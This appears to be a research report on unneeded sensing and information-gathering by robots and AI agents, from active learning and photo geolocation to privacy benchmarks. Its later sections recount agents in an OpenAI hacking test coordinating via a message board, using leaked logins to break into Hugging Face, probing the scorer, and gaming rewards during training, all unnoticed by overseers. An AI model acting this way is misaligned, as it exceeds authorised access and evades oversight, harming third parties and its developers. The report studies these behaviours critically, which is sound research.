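advantage = expected reward after the action − average expected reward

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a household robot takes ten seconds to walk to the kitchen and needs its camera for five of them to avoid obstacles and find the cup. For the other five seconds, every camera direction leads to the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero, and training doesn't push the robot toward looking at either the wall or the open study door. Where it looks then depends on chance and on habits it learned in other situations.

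Good's theorem implies that the task reward gives an agent that reasons well no reason to avoid looking at something unless looking would reduce its reward in some other way, such as by taking time or preventing it from seeing something more useful. Harm to the owner of a document it reads doesn't count unless the designers include that harm in the reward.

Some training methods encourage agents to vary where they look. Designers often add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards an agent for choosing its actions less predictably so that it tries more of them. Hari and colleagues tuned this bonus to keep the choice of gaze target at about 70% of its maximum entropy. When several targets are equally useful, the bonus favours looking at all of them. Shang and Ryoo found that such a bonus can hurt performance. With a 30-by-30-pixel window, one version of their agent scored 0.358 when the algorithm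 adjusted the bonus automatically and 0.730 when they fixed it at a low value.

Rewarding an agent for seeing more can also make it gather information that doesn't help with its task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) trained a drone with a steerable camera and tested a bonus for each small cube of space it saw for the first time. According to Gökbakan and colleagues, the bonus made the drone map more space but didn't help it reach its goal more often. Of these robot experiments, this one comes closest to measuring unneeded sensing, though the extra information was only about which parts of the space were empty.

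What an agent can do with something it happens to see also depends on what it stores. Gökbakan's robot uses its camera to build a map of the height of the ground, the position of the goal marker and where the robot has looked and walked, so it couldn't learn a document's title even if the camera pointed at it. The humanoid of Li and colleagues sees ordinary colour images, but its policy receives only six frames from the past five seconds. These robots are poorly equipped to use a secret later, though they could still threaten privacy if somebody stored their video. Robots with long memories and general-purpose language models would have less of this protection.

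### Models that choose what people label

In active learning, the model trains on each batch of new labels before it picks the next examples. The most common rule for picking them is *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the examples where the model's predictions are least certain. One version scores each example by the entropy of the model's predicted label probabilities.

Suppose a model answers questions about pictures. For one question, it gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, for an uncertainty score of 0.47 bits. Another question asks what is on a shelf that holds four objects, and the model gives each object a probability of 25%, for a score of 2 bits. Uncertainty sampling picks the shelf question to label because its score is higher. But different people will name different objects, so more labels won't make the model any surer. An agent that can't stop watching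 an unpredictable television has much the same problem.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this problem on a large scale. They tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four sets of questions about pictures. Overall, the methods did no better than picking questions at random. To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded how confident it became in each correct answer. It never learned 25–30% of the examples in one large dataset. The active-learning methods picked many of these "impossible" examples early on, and moved to easier ones only when the impossible ones began to run out.

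Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 of the impossible examples from each of the two largest datasets and found that all of them belonged to recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it, while others were ambiguous or needed too many steps of reasoning. The researchers call these groups *collective outliers*. When they removed half of the pool, including most of the outliers, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing less of the pool brought a smaller benefit.

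This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't provide a practical fix, because the researchers needed all the labels to find the outliers. Bickford Smith and colleagues also doubt that filtering would work in general, since it is often hard to tell in advance which examples are relevant. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) found the same outlier problem in a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty-based methods recovered when the researchers removed the outliers, but some of the hard-to-learn examples were important for good performance on new data.

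Later results depend on the kind of data. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be* (2025) tested models that predict the energy of materials unlike those in their training data. Picking materials at random worked as well as, or better than, picking those on which several models disagreed most. But *LLMaAA* (2023), which uses language models to label text, matched the performance of random selection with 30–40% as much data. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) also favours uncertainty sampling for data in tables. Uncertainty sampling tends to fail when the pool contains many examples that the model can't learn from.

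These studies come closer than the robot experiments to measuring wasted information-seeking, because Karamcheti and colleagues counted how many unlearnable examples each method chose. But the outliers still belonged to the assigned task, and none of the studies checked whether the chosen examples contained private facts. Choosing an example usually means showing it to a person, so a method that prefers unusual medical records or personal photographs might expose the people who are easiest to identify.

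### Models that find private facts in photographs

Models that answer questions about images often miss small details in large pictures. Many can now crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer, a technique that OpenAI's o3 model made popular. Developers often train this skill with reinforcement learning. Each zoom is a sensing action because it lets the model read details it couldn't make out before, even though they were already in the original file.

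Researchers saw early on that zooming could threaten privacy, since a letter on a wall or a small university emblem can reveal where someone lives or studied. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4V to name three regions of a photograph worth a closer look, then gave it enlarged versions of them. This improved the model's accuracy at inferring precise locations by up to 6.6%.

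Newer models are good at this task. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models on photographs that included selfies taken in private settings, and most of the models located them better than non-experts did. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary photographs from around the world and found that models can still work out where a photograph was taken without metadata or obvious identifiers, by combining the remaining visual clues. Broad features such as the landscape mostly helped with the general area, while precise answers relied more on small, distinctive clues. Editing a few of these clues made the models much less accurate.

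There is little recent evidence on how much zooming helps, although one would expect it to help if small clues matter most. *SpotAgent* (2026) placed 11.53% of photographs within a kilometre when zoom was its only tool. A fine-tuned version without tools placed 10.03%, and the original model placed 3.97%. This suggests that training contributed more than zooming, but the figures come from separate tests that may differ in other ways. The evidence for searching outside the photograph is clearer. In *LocationAgent* (2026), removing either image search or text search lowered accuracy.

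These results show that models can find private facts, but not that they look for them on their own initiative. The researchers asked for the location, so zooming in on a street sign was what the task required. *Doxing via the Lens* also found that the models often use private clues and have no built-in mechanism to stop them.

### Did the model need to zoom?

Other studies test whether zooming helps models answer ordinary questions. *VisualNeedle* (2026) let models request crops of crowded scenes but secretly replaced the crops with random parts of the picture. With these random crops, GPT-5.4 answered 23.67% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.67%. Both scored higher than they did without tools but lower than they did with the crops they requested, so the models were using what they chose to see.

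In easier pictures, many zooms seem unnecessary. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that the enlarged image often didn't affect the answer, and that models could often answer without zooming. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies which found that training models to use visual tools helps mainly by improving the models themselves, and less through the images the tools return. Even a zoom that changes the answer may not reveal anything new. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes earlier work in which enlarging a whole picture, without adding any detail, changed many answers.

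The explanation for robots probably applies to these extra zooms too. If a model earns reward for a correct answer and zooming barely reduces that reward, training does little to discourage unnecessary zooms. Explicit zooms do leave a record of where the model looked. Some developers train models on enlarged images so that the models can answer without zooming, which removes that record.

Most measures of zooming check whether a crop contained enough of the right information, not whether it contained too much. In *CodeV* (2025), another model judges whether any of the crops shows the object in question. *ZoomLynx* (2026) measures *coverage*:

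coverage = area of the evidence inside the crop ÷ total area of the evidence

By this measure alone, a crop of the whole picture gets a perfect score, however much irrelevant material it includes.

*$R^2$* (2026) comes closest to measuring unneeded sensing. It labels each zoom "necessary", "redundant" or "unclear". A zoom is necessary if it reveals a detail that matters to the question and was hard to make out before. It is redundant if the answer was already clear or if the crop adds nothing relevant. But the "redundant" label doesn't distinguish a crop of a blank wall from a crop of somebody's address. No published study appears to have counted how often models zoom in on private details unrelated to the question.

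## Can unneeded sensing hide inside normal task behaviour?

Unneeded sensing can hide inside normal task behaviour, at least in simulation and when somebody puts it there on purpose. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) changed how an ordinary motion planner scores its paths. The simulated robot still reached its goals, but its camera had people in view for more than half of its path on average. No published experiment seems to show a robot learning to do this without such a change.

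That difference matters because a robot can end up with the same footage of a person in several ways. Someone may have deliberately given it the goal of collecting the footage (a *planted objective*). It may have recorded the person only because they were in front of its camera while it worked (a *side effect*). Or training may have produced a way of sensing that collects the footage because the information earns the agent more reward (a *learned strategy*). Only a learned strategy would be evidence that agents come to gather information because it serves their goals.

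### The double-agent cost function

A motion planner works out how a robot can get from one position to another without hitting anything. For a robot with many joints, a position is a long list of numbers that includes every joint angle, and roboticists call it a *configuration*. Shome and colleagues used a standard planner called PRM*, which works like this:

1. Pick many random configurations and discard those in which the robot would hit something.
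2. Join nearby configurations with short movements, which produces a network like a road map.
3. Give each movement a cost, normally its length, and search the network for the cheapest route from start to goal.

The researchers kept the same road map throughout and changed only the costs. Their simulated robot was a Fetch, which has wheels, one arm and a movable head. They approximated its camera's view as a cone 42 degrees wide and 2 metres long. They drew a sphere with a 40-centimetre radius around each simulated person's head and counted a privacy violation whenever the cone touched a sphere.

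The cost of a path depends on a number w, the *privacy weight*. For a robot that is supposed to violate privacy, w is negative and the formula is

cost = (length with people in view) ÷ |w| + (length without people in view) × |w|

Each stretch of the path gets a lower penalty if the camera is on somebody and a higher one if it isn't. A positive weight does the reverse, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary planning.

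Suppose a robot can choose between two paths. Path A is 10 metres long, with people in view for 4 metres. Path B is 13 metres long, with people in view for 9 metres.

| | Ordinary planning | Weight −2 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10 | 4 ÷ 2 + 6 × 2 = 14 | 4 × 2 + 6 ÷ 2 = 11 |
| Path B | 13 | 9 ÷ 2 + 4 × 2 = 12.5 | 9 × 2 + 4 ÷ 2 = 20 |

An ordinary robot takes path A, and so does one that protects privacy. With a weight of −2, the robot takes path B and still finishes its task. It travels 30% further and has people in view for more than twice the distance. (Metres make the example simple. The real planner measures how far the configuration changes, so turning the camera adds to the length too.)

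Unlike a curiosity bonus, which rewards novelty, the formula doesn't reward the robot for footage. Every metre still adds to the path's cost, so the robot has no reason to circle somebody indefinitely. Path B has a lower cost only because it has 4 metres without people in view and path A has 6. At a weight of −2, the robot will travel up to 4 extra metres with people in view to avoid 1 metre without them, so its path can never be more than four times as long as the shortest one. At a weight of −10 the limit is a hundred times, so a large weight could make the robot's behaviour look very odd. In this example, though, a weight of only about −1.6 is enough to make the robot choose path B.

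### What the simulations found

Shome and colleagues tested three scenes. In two, the robot moved an arm with a wrist camera opposite one person or three people, as it might at a shop counter. In the third, it drove across a floor with nine people and could turn the camera in its head. They ran the robot 100 times with random starts and goals, measuring the length of each path and the *privacy violation fraction*, the share of the path along which the camera cone touched at least one sphere.

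At a weight of −2, people were in view for an average fraction of more than 0.58 of the path in every scene, while the paths were on average less than 1.4 times as long as normal. More negative weights kept people in view for more of the path, but made the paths much longer. Shome and colleagues warn that someone designing a double agent could look for settings that collect a lot of data while reducing performance only slightly.

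With ordinary planning, the robot also captured people on camera, although the cost function had no term for them. In the scene with three people, somebody was in view along about a quarter of the path on average. Planning to keep people out of view cut that fraction to below 0.25% in every scene, and the paths stayed relatively short. The researchers conclude that a robot protects privacy only if its designers deliberately include privacy in the cost function.

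The ordinary planner better fits this report's definition of a hidden channel, because its cost function doesn't include what the camera sees, and an overseer who checks whether tasks are finished wouldn't look at that either. The double agent's cost function scores the sensing, so anyone who can read the code will find the formula. Its behaviour is hidden only from people who see the robot but not its code, such as those working next to it.

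The people in these simulations stood still, and the planner was told where their heads were, so the protective result looks better than it would be in practice. A robot that almost never points its camera at people can't use that camera to see them step into its path, and Shome and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may need some of this data to operate safely. The violation fraction also counts any head inside the cone, even if the picture wouldn't have identified anybody.

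A more important limit is that the researchers wrote the violating cost by hand. The planner minimised that formula, so the watching did not emerge from training. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can watch people a great deal without doing its job much worse, but it doesn't show how likely a robot is to start doing so.

### When the people move

Later work from the same laboratory shows that a robot can keep moving people in view too. Meng, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Look as You Leap*, built a planner that does this openly and for a good reason. One of its intended uses is a robot tutor that watches trainee nurses for lapses in sterile technique while it moves around the room. The cost of each movement is

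1 − α × (quality of the view) + (1 − α) × (length of the movement)

where both quality and length are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The quality of the view is a prediction of how confidently a face detector would find the nurse's face from there. With α set to 0.8, as in most of the experiments, a movement with a perfect view costs 0.8 less than an equally long one with no view at all. The formula differs from the double agent's, but it also makes a path cheaper when the camera is on somebody.

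In a simulated ward with two masked nurses, the robot detected at least one face 98% of the time. A planner that only kept the camera aimed at the point between the nurses detected one 32% of the time, because it took a shortcut behind them and mostly saw the backs of their heads. Getting the better view made the robot's path about two-thirds longer. In a simulated home, where the robot had to track objects such as a cup, its path was about twice as long as that of a planner that chose the route first and aimed the camera afterwards.

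Meng and colleagues also tested real robots. One had to fetch tools for a nurse from either of two cabinets. It set off for the left cabinet while the nurse faced left, then switched to the right cabinet when she turned, so that it could still see her face. In another test, a robot arm reached for an object near a seated person, with a wooden board partly in the way. The arm took a longer route over the board and saw the person stop reading to have a drink, which it missed on the shortest route.

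The robot needed this sensing because watching the nurse was part of its job. But the same movements would be unneeded in a robot that only had to get the tools. A bystander who saw that robot drive to the right-hand cabinet would have no reason to suspect that its choice depended on somebody's face. Meng and colleagues cite the double-agent study and suggest adding privacy constraints to their planner.

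### What an observer could notice

A robot has to know where people are to avoid hitting them, so a camera pointed at a person isn't suspicious in itself. As Shome and colleagues put it, "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you." To detect unneeded sensing, an observer would have to notice that the robot was looking for longer, or more closely, than safety required. In their review of active visual perception, Li and colleagues argue that a system has to control not only where it looks but also how much of a scene it observes, for how long, and what happens to the observation later. Somebody standing next to the robot can judge only roughly how much it observes and for how long, and can't tell what happens to the observation later.

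A detour is weak evidence too, since robots take longer routes for many reasons, including to protect privacy. *PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) considers a robot that has to carry something sensitive, such as a classified file, through an office building without exposing it to more people than necessary. The system draws several possible routes on a map and asks a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, to pick the most private one. In tests on maps of three buildings, the chosen routes were 47% to 62% longer than the shortest ones, and a privacy-risk score calculated from the map was 35% to 53% lower. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but these robots made longer detours than the average double agent with a weight of −2, so an overseer who flagged every robot that took a long route might mostly flag those protecting privacy.

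People are also bad at judging what a robot can see. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, asked 41 people to build a model aeroplane with help from Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera covers only 54 degrees. Before asking for each part or tool, participants had to decide whether Pepper could see it. They were right 66% of the time, and the results were inconclusive on whether this was better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7. Accuracy rose to 85% when augmented-reality glasses made the robot's eyes look more deeply set, and to 95% when the glasses showed blocks on the table marking the edges of its view. Confidence was about the same in every condition, so participants without these aids didn't realise they needed help.

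Earlier research suggests that people often assume a robot has as wide a field of view as they do. This mistake would lead them to overestimate how much the robot is watching them. But people can't judge whether a camera has stayed on them too long unless they can tell when it is on them.

Few people seem to be looking out for unneeded sensing. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study about social robots for the home, participants were not primarily concerned about the robot's ability to move, though a few described how it could make other privacy risks worse. Some had resigned themselves to losing privacy. Shome and colleagues cite research which found that people are more comfortable around robots than around plain cameras, and more willing to expose themselves in front of robots. People may care more when a study draws their attention to movement. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving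 Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), the image resolution people would allow depended on how close the robot was to a private object.

An overseer with access to the robot's data can see more than a bystander but can still be misled. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a robot that blurs every face it sees. Its movement log could still reveal that its owner has Parkinson's disease, because the log records how often the robot fetches tremor medication. An overseer who checked only the pictures would conclude that the robot was protecting its owner's privacy. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) raises the same problem for robots that keep their camera images private and share only a summary for the task, since others may still be able to infer private facts from it.

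No published study seems to have tested whether people watching a double agent at work notice anything wrong. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would show whether a path 1.4 times the normal length looks strange to them.

### Robot vacuums

In the best-known case of a home robot collecting intimate pictures, the pictures were used as training data, and the robot had no hidden goal. In 2020, workers in Venezuela were labelling pictures taken inside people's homes to help train iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners to recognise objects. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the workers shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups. One showed a woman sitting on the toilet, and others showed a minor. The magazine revealed the leak in December 2022.

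The pictures came from test versions of the vacuum. iRobot said that no customer data was involved and that the people in the homes were employees or paid volunteers who had agreed to the recording. At least some of the machines had a sticker stating that video was being recorded. Nearly a dozen testers told the magazine they were concerned about how the company had handled their data. The general agreement they had signed allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning, but it didn't say that people outside the company would look at them.

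iRobot wanted pictures of ordinary homes, and the vacuum took them wherever it cleaned. The camera was not hidden, and there is no sign that the vacuum looked for people. The intimate images were a side effect of an openly stated purpose, and they became a public harm only when contractors passed them on. The company had encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the spaces where the robot worked. But a moving robot is much harder to avoid than a fixed camera, and the person who signed the agreement was responsible for everyone else in the house.

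Fan and colleagues expect robots to cause such side effects whenever their designers reward only task success. A robot looking for one object in a bedroom may scan the entire room, including personal belongings unrelated to the task.

### Voice assistants

An ordinary design choice can cause smart speakers to regularly make unwanted recordings. The speakers analyse all the sound around them for a wake word such as "Alexa", and are supposed to send audio to the manufacturer's servers only after they hear one. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television programmes, news and other audio to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, and generated words that sounded like the wake words. They collected more than 1,000 sounds that set a speaker off by mistake.

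They also took apart the software of an Amazon Echo to see how this happens. The device scores each sound from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the wake word, and starts sending audio if the score is above 0.57. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call. A lower threshold makes the speaker miss fewer real commands but react to more sounds that aren't commands. Any threshold low enough to detect its owner's commands reliably will probably also let through some private conversation.

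Amazon's servers then check the wake word again. If they reject it, the speaker stops after sending one or two seconds of audio, but if they also mistake the sound for the wake word, it can send ten seconds or more. The Echo and the other assistants always had a light on while sending audio, except for Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to send some uncertain cases to the server to be checked with its light off. A light like this gives people more warning than a robot's lingering camera does, but it helps only if somebody is looking at the speaker.

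In 2019, the *Guardian* reported claims by an Apple subcontractor who listened to Siri recordings to judge whether the assistant had started correctly. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, the subcontractor said that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio. A lawsuit followed, and Apple agreed in January 2025 to settle it for $95 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The settlement covers devices that people owned between September 2014 and December 2024. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about its own assistant, subject to a judge's approval.

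The users who sued Google complained about accidental recordings, but they also accused the company of recording private conversations and passing them on to send users targeted advertising. Scientific American mentions a similar complaint from the Apple case, in which somebody talked to a doctor about a surgical procedure and then saw an advertisement for it. If a company did use accidental recordings in this way, a side effect would have become useful to it, and it would have less reason to fix the problem. The settlements don't establish that this happened, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell an accident from a planted objective when their only evidence is a recording that shouldn't exist.

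### Could training produce it?

A learned strategy would be harder to recognise than a side effect or a planted objective, because it would not be written in a formula or intended by anyone. The swivelling robot eye described in the previous section learned to follow people's hands, but this helped it find the object it needed. *Unneeded* sensing would be a learned strategy only if the information helped the agent with something other than its assigned task.

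In the closest experiment, Meng and colleagues compared their planner with a system trained by reinforcement learning, which they rewarded both for progress towards the goal and for a good view of an object. The trained system detected the object about 76% of the time, but it reached its goal in only 57% of trials, compared with more than 95% for the planner, and took much longer paths. The researchers think it had learned to put good viewpoints ahead of reaching the goal. However, they had rewarded those viewpoints themselves and trained the system only briefly, so it was pursuing an objective they had given it, but to excess. The behaviour was also poorly hidden, because people would soon notice a robot that failed at nearly half of its jobs.

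A planted objective could be much harder to find in a trained neural network. With PRM*, deleting the privacy weight immediately restores ordinary behaviour. But, as with a curiosity bonus, a network trained on the same cost function can keep watching people after somebody deletes the formula, and the remaining code contains nothing to explain why. Shome and colleagues point to research on undetectable backdoors that change how machine-learning models behave. Without training records, an investigator who found such a robot might be unable to tell whether its designers had planted the behaviour or it had developed during training.

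Sensing that is only a side effect of the task is easier to identify. Suppose the investigator asks everybody in the room to sit somewhere else. As long as nobody blocks its way, a robot that filmed them by chance will keep to its old path and film the empty chairs, while one that was filming them deliberately will change its path to bring them back into view.

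## Have AI agents gone looking for information they were not given?

Software agents have looked for information they were not given. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The reason they gave most often was to learn how their work would be scored. Agents doing ordinary office tasks also obtain records they don't need. In one test, this happened in as many as half of the cases, though nothing suggests that agents seek these records for another purpose.

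### Files, servers and web pages

A software agent perceives its surroundings by requesting files, database records or web pages, whose contents become its next observation. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) describes web agents with the same POMDP model that applied to the robot in the corridor, so opening a page is a sensing action, like turning a camera.

Gathering information takes much less effort for a software agent than for a robot. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two laboratory results from a patient's record. It can ask the database for those two fields, or type an asterisk to ask for every field, including the patient's national identity number and home address. Either way it makes one request. A reward for finishing quickly gives the agent no reason to choose the narrow request, which takes slightly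 longer to write.

Requests are also easy to record, though the records only help if somebody reads them. A log can contain every request an agent made and exactly what came back, whereas a record of a robot's movements may not show what its camera picked up.

Software agents can also access files and servers without the owners' permission. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. For example, an agent told to consult only a calendar may still be able to open the inbox, because the instruction doesn't restrict its access.

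### Office agents that read too much

*AgentDAM* was an early test of whether agents use only the personal data a task needs. It has 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate on code. Each task comes with a conversation or email thread that mixes relevant facts with irrelevant private ones. In one example, the agent had to approve a proposed code change, and the conversation mentioned that a colleague would soon be away. The agent approved the change and mentioned the absence in its comment.

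In their default set-up, most of the agents leaked private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks. But the agents had received these facts along with the task, so the test measures how often they disclose private information, not whether they search for it. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also found that models share private information more often while doing a task than their answers about whether sharing it is appropriate would suggest.

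An agent can reveal private information when it looks something up. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gave three commercial models 20 realistic tasks and found that 81–88% of their requests to other software contained at least one unnecessary private detail. In a weather query, a model sent a full street address and the time of a cardiology appointment, although the weather service needed only the city.

*PrivacyPeek* addresses the question more directly because it measures what agents obtain. Before testing any model, Zhang and colleagues decided what information each of 1,182 tasks required, counting an item as necessary only if the task could not be completed correctly without it. They then checked whether the data returned to the agent included anything they had listed as unnecessary. An agent could fail by opening an unrelated file, by loading a patient's full history when the task concerned only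 today, or by reading a document whose name included a warning not to read it.

Across ten agents, the share of cases with unneeded data ranged from 7% to 52%. Five of the agents also did the tasks with an added instruction about privacy:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Obtained unneeded data | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16% | 10% |
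| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |

Agents that completed more tasks generally obtained more unneeded data, but completing more tasks didn't require it. Four of the ten agents each completed about 80% of the tasks but obtained unneeded data at rates of 18%, 21%, 29% and 48%. GPT-5.1 completed more tasks than any of those four, with a rate of only 21%. Over-collection therefore seems to depend a good deal on how developers trained the model.

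These rates probably exaggerate how often agents over-collect in everyday use, since Zhang and colleagues built every case around an opportunity to take too much. Their standard is also strict, because it counts a file as unnecessary if it would only help the agent confirm its answer. In one case, a user asks for a scholarship report as a Word document, and a spreadsheet with the same name contains details of psychiatric treatment. The researchers knew the spreadsheet wasn't needed, but an agent can't be sure of that before opening it, so opening it may have had a positive value of information given what the agent knew. It is harder to excuse an agent that requests every field in a patient's record when it could have listed the field names first.

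The data remains available to the agent afterwards. When the researchers took away the agents' tools and asked a follow-up question, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed a protected fact in 88% of the cases in which it had obtained unneeded data. Still, the agents showed no sign of having collected the data for later use, so this unneeded sensing is not evidence of instrumental information gathering.

All the tasks in *PrivacyPeek* had a permitted way to finish. *GapLeak* found that agents lacking information they need turn to sources they are not authorised to use. An attacker then used a website to persuade the agents to reveal what they had collected. Instructions to use as little information as possible only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without encouragement from an outside attacker.

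### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its account begins with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test in early July, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

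Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave notes for other agents on a shared service for installing software, and it used them to ask for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flags, so they began a large effort to find out how the scorer worked.

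The agents turned to Hugging Face because one of them noticed a restricted dataset there of records from another model's attempts at a similar test. It thought the records might be useful and asked whether anybody had a login. The next day, another agent found working login details that people had exposed on the internet. On July 11, agents used security flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the message board quickly joined in. They reached private code and some private database records before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

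METR used AI models to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
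| A chance to reset the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. One of the attack's leaders reasoned that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration". This is close to what theorists mean when they call information a convergent goal, because the agent expected the logs to be useful before it knew what was in them.

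The agents understood that they were crossing a boundary, but this rarely stopped them. "The user only authorizes target server," one wrote in its reasoning. One agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

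### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. An agent normally can't see how its work is scored, because its run ends when it submits. The message board let other agents learn something about what happened after one agent submitted. Using a submission this way could spoil it, and the agent that submitted would no longer be running when the others found out.

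The value of information, as defined earlier, doesn't explain this behaviour if each agent cares only about its own reward, because a fact that arrives after an agent's last decision can't improve any of its decisions. The experiments make sense if the agents also valued the others' success, and many of them did write about helping "peers" or "the collective". It also mattered that some had little to lose. One agent with plenty of time left believed it had already spoiled its chances with the scorer and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

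Some agents were reluctant to risk their own tasks for information. The agent that first proposed these experiments prepared a more ambitious one, then cancelled it. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. Others agreed to take part only under pressure from agents whose role was to recruit volunteers. The successful experiments that METR describes revealed little more than the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

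OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents feared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that the attack did not improve their scores. Information about the scorer was valuable to them only because of their false belief about the check. An overseer who calculated the value of information from the real scoring rules would have concluded that these agents had no reason to search.

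OpenAI also did not notice the attack while it was happening, although its systems recorded nearly everything the agents did. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19 and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The agents' information gathering stayed hidden during that period because it did not affect the score and nobody was examining it.

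### How far to trust METR's account

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

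The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so AI models did most of the reading. METR found these models made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but can't rule that out. METR also had no time to check the classification of motives closely.

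Even an accurate classification would cover only the reasons that agents wrote down, which may not be what caused their behaviour. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. They disagree about which information mattered most, but both describe agents breaking into another company's systems to find information.

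### What OpenAI found in training

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. To find out where the behaviour came from, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model. It found that the model had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of its tools. Some of these searches led to reward, which made the model more likely to search again. OpenAI published a graph of the trend but gave no numbers in the text.

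OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, copied it and earned the reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent explored its surroundings until it discovered that its browser had administrator powers, which it used to change the time.

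These cases are good evidence of a learned strategy. Nobody planted it, and the agents did not just come across the information while doing the work as intended. The robot experiments provide no comparable evidence. But the agents used the information to complete the assigned task in a way the designers hadn't intended, not to pursue an unrelated goal.

Another internal OpenAI model, besides the research model, also caused trouble at the edge of its permitted environment. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes a July 2026 statement about this model, which OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. The statement gives no rate for the behaviour.

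### A hacking test, persistence or a search for useful information?

The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident may have been specific to the hacking test. OpenAI had asked them to break into software and had switched off safeguards that would normally block such work. Searching for passwords and hidden files is an ordinary part of that task. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". It reports that in preliminary experiments on the same test, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

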